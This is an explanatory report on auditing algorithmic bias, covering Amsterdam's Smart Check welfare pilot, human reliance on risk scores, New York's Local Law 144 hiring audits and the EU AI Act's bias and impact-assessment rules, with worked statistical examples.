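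In August 2021 Twitter also published the cropping code and offered prizes for finding other harms. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Another entrant found that it favoured English text over Arabic in images containing both, which a team that reads only English would be unlikely to test for.

This kind of local knowledge matters even more for finding bias in language models, because people elsewhere may not recognize a stereotype about a region or an accent. In late 2024, a Singapore government agency and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. The participants wrote prompts in English and in their own languages.

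The results of such exercises are easy to mistake for the rate of biased answers in ordinary use. If 100 people make 20 attempts each and provoke 300 biased answers, the 15% success rate applies to people trying to provoke such answers. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, an assessor would check the answers to a random sample of everyday requests for the kinds of failure the testers found.

### Watching how staff use advice

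Many systems only advise, and a person makes the decision. Staff can create a gap between groups that appears only in a log of their decisions, as the loan officers did when they overruled a lender's model. Suppose a benefits office's software flags applicants for investigation, and the log shows that caseworkers dismiss 30% of the flags in group A but only 15% in group B.

To learn the reason, someone has to watch the work. An observer might sit with caseworkers for a week and note what they open, how long they spend on it and when they ask a colleague. Perhaps many people in B have foreign bank statements, which take 20 minutes longer to check, and a caseworker with 40 files to finish passes those cases on. The remedy would then be more time or a translator, and a warning about prejudice would not address the cause. Caseworkers may behave better when watched, so the observer should compare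 that week's decisions with earlier weeks' decisions.

An experiment can show how much the advice itself changes decisions. In Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, the participants were online workers who predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or get arrested again before trial. Some also saw a risk score from an algorithm, and more accurate predictions earned more money. The pull of the advice on a decision can be written as

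pull = (prediction with advice − prediction without) ÷ (advice − prediction without).

If people put a defendant's risk at 40% on their own and at 52% after seeing a score of 60%, they have moved 12 of the 20 points toward the score, a pull of 0.6. If they move only to 46% for a similar defendant of another race, the pull is 0.3. Both defendants received the same score, so testing the algorithm alone would not reveal the difference.

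Green and Chen found unequal responses of this kind. The scores led participants to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. People who saw the scores still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. Green and Chen's second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), added decisions about loans. Advice generally made predictions more accurate, but participants were again bad at recognising when to trust it and used it unequally.

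The scores can also make people more cautious, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on this work. Extra caution can widen a gap between groups even if people with the same score are treated the same way. Suppose a judge used to detain defendants with a risk above 60% and now detains those above 50%. If 10% of group A and 25% of group B fall between those levels, the detention rate rises by 10 percentage points for A and 25 for B.

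Online workers have no training as judges and will never meet the defendants, so results from real workplaces matter more, but those results are mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what it calls the first field experiment of this kind, in which a judge received risk scores in randomly selected cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them, though they may have made the judge stricter with men. Alex Albright (2019), by contrast, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black.

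Staff can also correct a system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-protection hotline where a software fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, probably because they had other information about the family.

An organisation can't assume that any of these results will hold in its own offices. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that a machine's recommendations gain authority from workplace rules as well as from people's beliefs about them. A caseworker who needs a manager's signature to reject a flag will probably reject fewer. Even a local trial needs care, because its design can change how people decide, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explains. For example, a judge who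 sees scores in nine out of ten cases may come to rely on them more than one who sees them in one out of ten.

### Smart Check and its first results

Smart Check, Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, papers and summary results. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis in June 2025. The main article, written with MIT Technology Review, is also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, covers the same investigation and reports that the city mainly wanted to keep vulnerable people from receiving money they would later have to repay.

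When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether the application needed an investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

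The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which builds a score mostly by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised it. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some groups, the model could learn to flag those groups too often. Over half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider welfare population.

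Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The table does not show how much of that difference came from the applicants and how much from the people who judged them.

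The city chose the second row, the "false positive share", to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

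The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing staff with AI. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The developers tried to correct the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. A standard version of this method gives each combination of group and label the weight

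weight = number expected if group and label were unrelated ÷ actual number.

Suppose the training data contain 500 Western applicants, of whom 200 needed investigation, and 500 non-Western applicants, of whom 300 did. If group and label were unrelated, 250 applicants in each group would have needed investigation. Each Western case that needed investigation is therefore weighted 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25, and each such non-Western case 250 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.83. For cases that needed no investigation, the weights are reversed. The model then learns from weighted data in which the rate of cases needing investigation is 50% in both groups.

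In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened, and an existing bias against full-time parents grew. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

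The live pilot began in 2023, in April according to city documents and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. The bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Applicants with children also got more wrong flags. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed.

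The city's account is more favourable. Open Research Amsterdam, a city research platform, states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so there were no caseworkers' flags from the same months for comparison. Both judgements about performance are therefore less certain than they would have been with a side-by-side trial.

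"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the bias results, given the size of the pilot. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 96 women (12%) and 79 men (9.9%). The ratio of the two rates would be 1.22, as in the pilot, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.92 to 1.61. The true gap could be zero or more than twice as large as measured. At those rates, a reliable test would need about 3,400 applicants of each sex, more than four times the size of the pilot.

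Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, who needed investigation much less often than the people in the training data. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags. It is still unclear why the bias changed direction.

### What the statistics found and what the objectors raised

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had advised the city to stop the project. City staff had presented it to the council in autumn 2021, and members remained unconvinced after two further meetings. They objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the public had no democratic control over the city's algorithms, and that the plan used too much personal data. They also wrote that screening everyone this way was disproportionate because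 only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, added that balancing the results by nationality could leave migrant women worse off than other women or migrant men. He also thought the city was solving the wrong problem, and asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

| Concern | Who raised it | What a bias test could settle |
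|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags for people without Dutch nationality | City analysts | The size of the gap |
| Wrong flags for applicants with children | Journalists | The size of the gap, once someone checked |
| Worse treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women | De Zwart | The size of the gap, if the groups are large enough |
| Screening everyone to find a few cases of fraud | Participation Council | Nothing; the 3% is a fact, but whether it justifies the intrusion is a judgement |
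| Looking for overpayments instead of people who miss out | De Zwart | Nothing; this concerns the purpose of the system |

The bias against applicants with children was statistical, and the city could have found it with an easy calculation on data it had. But a spokesperson confirmed that the city's analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, and it took outsiders to suggest doing so.

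The bottom two concerns would have remained even if the pilot had found no gaps. The pilot's failure also does not prove the objectors right about them. Even if Smart Check treated everyone equally, a person could consider it worthwhile or an unacceptable intrusion.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the project could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

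Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. The sample-size calculation suggests they would have needed at least that long to measure the gap properly. But the extra evidence would have come from thousands of real applicants, some of whom would have faced needless investigations.

Stopping did not remove bias, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that returning to the old process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council's members had always said so.

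The city later planned a better test of its staff. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter about the treatment of welfare applicants, describes a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks are useful because they include people nobody suspected. If staff find errors in 20% of the suspicious files from one group and in 5% of that group's randomly chosen files, their suspicion helps them find errors. If both figures are 5%, their suspicion works no better than random selection for that group.

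### Who speaks for a group, and what consultation changes

A committee of 15 cannot fully represent Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and it may not include anyone whose application was rejected. In the city's surveys, rejected applicants gave much lower scores for respect and trust than successful ones, and most rated the service as unsatisfactory. Complaints are a poor substitute for asking rejected applicants directly. Staff recorded 301 complaints about treatment from 2021 to 2023 but did not sort them by type, and only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description.

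The Participation Council closed in 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) limits its current advisory council to 12 seats and reserves at least six for clients or representatives of their organisations. Each organisation can have only one seat. The other members can include former clients and people who know many clients through their work or volunteering. These rules prevent one organisation from dominating, but an articulate volunteer may still speak more often than a client who is afraid of losing benefits. An assessor can compare the council's advice with a few private interviews, including some with people who were refused.

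Taking part is also work, since members of such a council have to read technical papers and attend meetings, and Twitter's users tested its cropping software for nothing. An organisation that pays consultants for advice can also pay residents and cover their travel and childcare. It should first check that the payment won't reduce the benefits of people on welfare. Without pay, the people with the least money work for free for the organisation that assesses them, and those who can't spare the time don't take part.

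The consultation in Amsterdam changed the model but not the decision to go ahead with it. After the Participation Council objected, the developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs. Open Research Amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial to the model's development. But the council had advised the city to abandon the project, and the city continued. Staff had already been working on Smart Check for about two years when they presented it. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved it, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Even if their distrust was strong, it doesn't weaken the argument about the 3%.

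A consultation can avoid some of this frustration if the organisation states beforehand which decisions are still open, including whether to build anything at all. Afterwards it should answer each objection in writing. If Amsterdam had already ruled out stopping, saying so would have let the council's members choose to spend their time on something else.

Participants will also disagree with one another, and a majority vote can hide this. In ECHO's hiring trial, eight of the 18 people who answered as applicants thought that testing on the wrong people would cost them money, and seven expected stress or worse health. Neither group made up half of the 18, so the majority table listed only lost opportunities. The statistical test later added back the loss of money but not the effect on health. Even one well-explained answer may be worth checking if it describes a rare but serious harm.

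It helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If one welfare recipient says that investigations delay payments by weeks and another says they don't, the assessor can look up the dates. But the assessor cannot use records to settle whether recipients should accept more checks in exchange for fewer debts later. When recipients disagree about that, the assessor should report both positions with their reasons and name the official who has to choose.

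## Whether contextual bias can be audited

In a bias audit, someone checks a system for unfairness against stated criteria and reports the result. Selection rates are easy to audit because people can agree in advance on what to count. Criteria are harder to define for an assumption that nobody noticed or a goal that head office chose. New York City and European Union laws on checking AI for bias differ in how far they go beyond statistics.

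### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in New York City. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit has to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that for a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. That share can differ greatly from the share that gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 520 from A and 480 from B score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If A's scores are more spread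 out and the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, 130 might be from A and 70 from B, a ratio of 0.54.

The law sets no minimum ratio and covers only statistical bias. An audit of the shop chain's software for choosing managers would not have to cover disability or age, so it could miss both the applicant with the hand tremor and the gap between older and younger applicants. The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether staying for two years is a good measure of how well someone runs a shop.

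### How employers responded

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures don't generalize well to other parts of the job market.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so these results don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two firms could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't apply, a situation Wright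 and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply. Galdón-Clavell cites the 5% as a share of covered employers, but it is a share of the employers studied.

Employers may be publishing mainly the audits that make them look good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help someone sue, and employers may worry about that more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

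Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit with 20 ratios counts toward that 53% even if only one is low, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. The underlying data were often poor, with race or sex missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if those applicants resembled the others.

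Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. The city has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

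### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data behind high-risk systems, which include most hiring software. Companies that develop these systems must use sufficiently representative data and examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These requirements concern statistical bias. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, also covers design choices and "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data are supposed to measure. The vendor of the shop software would have to explain why it treats two years of service as a measure of the ability to manage. The data must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the company intends the system to be used, which addresses context mismatch.

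All these duties depend on the system's intended purpose, but Article 10 doesn't require anyone to assess whether that purpose is good. A vendor could fully comply while helping the chain find managers who put up with sudden shift changes.

Article 27 comes closer to that question. It requires some organisations to carry out a documented impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Ragnedda and Ruiu explain that the organisation must describe the context of use, identify the affected groups, assess the risks, and plan how to reduce them and give redress. The law encourages it to involve affected people only "where appropriate". The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, so an ordinary chain of shops would not have to do an assessment.

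Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit. For AI in regulated products, Article 10 applies from 2 August 2028. Article 27 doesn't cover those products because it applies only to Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. Systems on the market by the start date are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a vendor could sell the chain an unchanged product in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

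A technical standard on bias, prEN 18283, will fill in much of the detail of Article 10, but it is still a draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that they would speed up their late work on standards for the Act and aim to finish by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes the draft's main steps. A company identifies the groups at risk, chooses and justifies a fairness measure for each risk, and, before testing, sets the largest error it will tolerate. It records these decisions in a "bias profile". The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of what happens to people afterwards.

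IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also gives developers and users of a system a framework for finding and reducing unjustified bias in its results. They can measure differences in the results statistically, but they need to consider the context to decide which differences are unjustified.

| Rule | Statistical bias | Contextual bias | What it leaves out |
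|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by race and sex | Nothing | Age, disability, the choice of target |
| Article 10 | Representative data and a search for biases | Assumptions behind the data; the setting of use | Whether the purpose is a good one |
| Article 27 | Risks to particular groups | Context of use, affected people and redress | Most private employers |
| prEN 18283 (draft) | Tests of data and output against a tolerance | Reasons for the choice of measure | Compulsory tests of real-world outcomes |

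The European rules therefore already assume that someone can check at least some contextual biases. Several objections suggest that such checks will not work.

### There is no agreed threshold

Auditors of statistical bias, like auditors of contextual bias, have to choose a threshold or report what they find and let others judge. They can compare an impact ratio with 0.8, and no comparable figure exists for a careless assumption, but 0.8 was never a legal limit and Local Law 144 doesn't use it.

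The European draft suggests a workable rule, which is to fix the tolerance before anyone sees the results. Napolitano adds that the draft requires evidence that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming so until someone proves otherwise. This requirement makes a large difference when samples are small. Suppose a company will tolerate a gap of five percentage points, and a test with 650 people in each group finds selection rates of 30% and 28%. The two-point gap has a 95% interval from about −3 to 7. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, and the company might call that a pass. But if the company has to show that the gap is below five points, it hasn't done so, because the interval extends above five. With 2,600 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5, and the system would pass.

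An assessor can test many suspected contextual biases in the same way by agreeing beforehand how large an effect would matter. The draft still lets the company choose its own tolerance, and a generous one makes the test easy to pass. Some questions also can't be measured on a scale, such as whether a chain ought to select people for their willingness to accept bad shifts. For those, the objection is correct, and inventing a score only hides the judgement involved.

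### Two assessors may reach different findings

Assessors of statistical bias disagree more than one might expect. The New York comptroller's staff reviewed 32 published bias audits that the city had already reviewed. The city had found one problem, and, as DLA Piper reports, the comptroller found at least 17 potential ones. Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

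kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If each of the 17 problems was in a different audit and one of them was the one the city found, the reviewers agreed on 16 of the 32 audits, or 50%. Given how often each reviewer found a problem, chance would produce 47% agreement. Kappa is then about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both reviewers were only checking published documents against a set of rules.

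Auditors also interpreted the rules differently. Local Law 144 requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Agreement on contextual bias could well be worse, but the New York figures don't measure it. Two assessors could measure it by examining the same system independently, then calculating kappa on a shared list of suspicions. Clear procedures would probably improve agreement, since the comptroller found that the city's reviewers had not used their own workbook.

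Assessors can also report different problems without contradicting each other. Suppose one confirms 12 problems in a system and another confirms 10, with six on both lists. Together they have found 16, and having two lists, rather than one, makes it possible to estimate how many they missed. If they worked independently and every problem was equally easy to find, the likely total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so about four problems remain. The true number is probably higher, because obvious problems tend to appear on both lists. If one assessor confirms a problem and the other rules it out, the disagreement is more serious, and they should compare their evidence.

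### Nobody wrote the decisions down

Auditors can't inspect decisions that nobody recorded. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* covers a conference of auditors held before the EU adopted the AI Act. Gemma Galdón-Clavell said there that people don't document why they do things, so the auditor sees only the model. Jacob Metcalf, a technology researcher, added that firms often don't know whether their training data contain personal information.

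Galdón-Clavell ran into this problem in her later audit in Barcelona. Nobody at the employment agency recorded which search keywords the analysts chose or why they shortlisted one candidate over another. She could still measure who reached the shortlists, but she could not trace an unequal result to the choice that caused it.

Missing records therefore limit what an audit can explain more than what it can detect. An auditor can still interview staff, test the current system, and report the lack of records as a finding. Article 10 should make the next audit easier because it requires vendors to manage their design choices and assumptions deliberately. Auditors will still need to check when a vendor wrote down its reasons, because an explanation written the week before an audit isn't a record of the decision.

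### The auditor lacks access or depends on the client

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the New York rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law puts its duties on employers, who mostly lease their tools, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually sees the vendor's training data. In Barcelona, the platform's owner didn't share its matching rules or the results of any fairness tests, even with the public agency that paid for the service.

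Buyers can demand access before they choose a supplier. Computer Weekly reports that in New South Wales, a supplier's intellectual property rights had kept officials from inspecting a welfare decision. The state government changed its tendering terms, and the company had to hand over the information.

Outsiders can also find a lot without inside access. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, Napolitano reports, Facebook showed the preschool teacher advertisement to women 93% of the time and the mechanic advertisement to women 6% of the time. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand buys space in a sports magazine. Further counting could not show whether that reason was good enough. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and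 France decided in 2025 that the practice was discriminatory, though Meta rejected the French decision.

Auditors' financial ties to their clients are a harder problem than access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research suggesting that auditors who hope to sell a client other services are more likely to produce results the client likes. It also criticises an earlier audit of pymetrics, which makes game-based hiring tests, because the company helped to frame the auditors' questions. This matters especially for contextual bias, since a client can keep the most awkward question out of the audit without touching any data. Subcontracting further complicates independence. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that auditors of large online platforms may subcontract specialist work, and that lead auditors in finance already struggle to supervise subcontractors.

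A regulator could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company. Publishing audit reports would also help, because rivals and journalists could check the work. The law doesn't always require companies to disclose these reports, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). These weaknesses are serious, but they affect every audit that a client pays for, including a simple count of who got an interview.

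### Any complaint can count as contextual bias

Contextual bias can lie in a system's assumptions, goals, omissions or social setting, which together cover almost everything about it. Someone who dislikes the shop chain's software could call it a contextual bias that the software feels impersonal, that the vendor is too rich or that the puzzle is silly.

An auditor can prevent this by accepting an allegation only if it names a decision, a group that the decision harms and the way the harm happens. "The puzzle is silly" names only the decision. "The time limit makes people with hand tremors fail a test of something the job doesn't need" names all three. Whoever makes the allegation should also say what evidence would count against it. In the home-care company's audit, the suspicion that supervisors underrated non-native speakers met these conditions, and the assessor found no support for it.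 If an assessor investigates 30 suspicions and confirms every one, a reader has reason to question whether any evidence would have led the assessor to reject one.

The same reasoning applies to auditors who never find fault. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that marked tools as "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which the auditor failed a tool.

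A definition can also be too narrow. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry for prEN 18283, states that the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". An auditor who looked only for bias that the vendor and the chain did not want might miss a preference for people without small children, because head office wanted managers who would stay.

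### A checklist can be completed without inquiry

Computer Weekly quotes Shea Brown, who runs an auditing company, on the danger that "interrogation stops" once the questions are standard. The European Union's 2026 changes require the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for Article 27 assessments, with an automated tool, and allow organisations to reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This will save time but could also tempt people to copy old answers.

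Purely statistical audits have the same weakness. Local Law 144 allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicants' scores came from a random number generator and another whose data gave every group an identical selection rate. Both audits contained the required figures, but the figures had little to do with how the tools treat people.

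Spot checks take little effort and can catch unsupported entries. Suppose a company completes a form with 50 entries, 15 of which have no evidence behind them. A reviewer who picks five entries at random and asks to see the evidence has an 85% chance of catching at least one unsupported entry. With ten entries, the chance is 98%. An organisation can also test whether its auditor finds a problem it already knows about, such as an application form that a screen reader can't read.

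### Three ways to audit context

One way to audit contextual bias is to check the organisation's process, including whether it asked sensible questions, involved suitable people and kept records. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) follows this approach by adding criteria on governance and risk assessment to the New York bias audit. Auditors can check such criteria fairly consistently because they can confirm whether a document exists, but a careful process can still produce a bad decision.

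Another option is to turn each suspicion of bias into a prediction that could prove false. Galdón-Clavell did something close to this in Barcelona, mapping the points where bias might enter the hiring process and measuring outcomes at several of them. Testing predictions gives the strongest evidence about facts, including whether a target measures its construct, but it can't determine what the goal should be.

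Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to include a "power test" with four questions. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider? Who controls the data, the model and the contract? Who benefits, and who bears the errors and the extra work? Who can contest a decision and get it corrected? They warn that without these questions an audit can lead to "bias laundering", in which a political choice is turned into a technical target, passes its tests and is presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They would add the questions to existing assessments and procurement reviews rather than create a new agency.

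The shop chain's software shows how the approaches differ:

| Approach | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the process | A dated note from before the purchase explains why two years' service stands for ability, who approved it and which other measures the team rejected | No note exists, or someone wrote it after the auditor asked |
| Test predictions | Managers who stayed ran clearly better shops than those who left early | The two groups ran their shops about equally well |
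| Ask about power | Head office compared the software with giving more notice of shifts, consulted managers, and corrects mistaken rejections | Only head office and the vendor were involved, and appeals go unanswered |

To test the prediction about service, the auditor and the chain could agree in advance that managers who stayed should score at least 10 points higher on shop inspections marked out of 100. Suppose 90 managers stayed and 60 left early, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 12. The margin of error for the difference is then about four points. If the managers who stayed score two points higher, the true difference is probably between −2 and 6, which is below the 10-point target. The auditor should compare shops of similar size, because managers may leave difficult shops sooner.

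The puzzle needs a different test, since perhaps three applicants a year have a condition that affects it, too few for a bias to show in the chain's own figures. The auditor could invite 12 experienced shop managers with hand tremors to do one version with the time limit and an equally hard one without. Half would start with the timed version, so that practice doesn't distort the result. If seven fail only the timed version and nobody fails only the untimed one, chance is a poor explanation (p = 0.016). If 12 managers without tremors also do equally well on both versions, the time limit is excluding people for a reason unrelated to the job.

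An auditor can also test the question about appeals. The comptroller's staff checked New York's complaint system by making calls, and the shop chain's auditor could submit 20 appeals from volunteers whose applications contain a known error. The chain might pass if it corrected at least 18 within two weeks. By contrast, an auditor can establish that head office never considered giving managers four weeks' notice of their shifts, but whether it should have is debatable. Ragnedda and Ruiu don't set a pass mark, so the auditor would have to state one for each question or report the answer without a verdict.

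The three results can easily disagree. The vendor might have an excellent file on why it chose two years of service while the inspections show that the choice was wrong. The inspections should then count for more, because the file records only what people believed. Or the managers who stayed might really be better, so the target passes, but the chain still loses good managers who are parents because it changes their shifts without warning. A single overall pass would hide that problem, so the auditor should report the three results separately and say who in the company can act on each.

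### Whether standards should cover these judgements at all

Michael Veale, a digital rights academic, argues in Computer Weekly's report that legislators are wrongly pushing value-laden choices about fundamental rights onto standards bodies' technical committees, which should refuse them. He accepts standards for some procedures and technical details, but says that the political and the technical are deeply entwined in these systems and that separating them is hazardous. Jennifer Cobbe, a researcher at Cambridge, says that no audit can fix an inherently harmful system and that a democratic society may need to ban some uses.

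Europe's standard-setting process gives Veale's argument some support. *Standardised bias?* explains that Article 10 contains the principles but leaves much of the technical detail to standard-setting. According to the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, someone had to make a formal request in 2025 to find out which organisations the experts on the responsible committee belonged to. People can vote out a legislator who makes a bad rule about fairness, but few could name the members of a standards committee.

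The draft of prEN 18283 largely avoids deciding what is fair, which leaves the decision to each company rather than to voters. Napolitano points out that the bias profile stays between the company and the authorities, that most companies assess their own high-risk systems, and that applicants have no right to know in advance which version of fairness a company chose. An applicant rejected by the shop software could not find out that the vendor had tolerated a large gap, let alone argue that it was too large.

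It would be better for standards to specify what companies must record, test and publish, and for legislators, courts and the people affected to argue about the goals. Metcalf told the same conference that an assessment should give people a "foothold" to demand a change. The shop chain might provide that foothold by publishing one page with the software's purpose, its target, the tolerance, the test results and the name of someone who can change the shifts.
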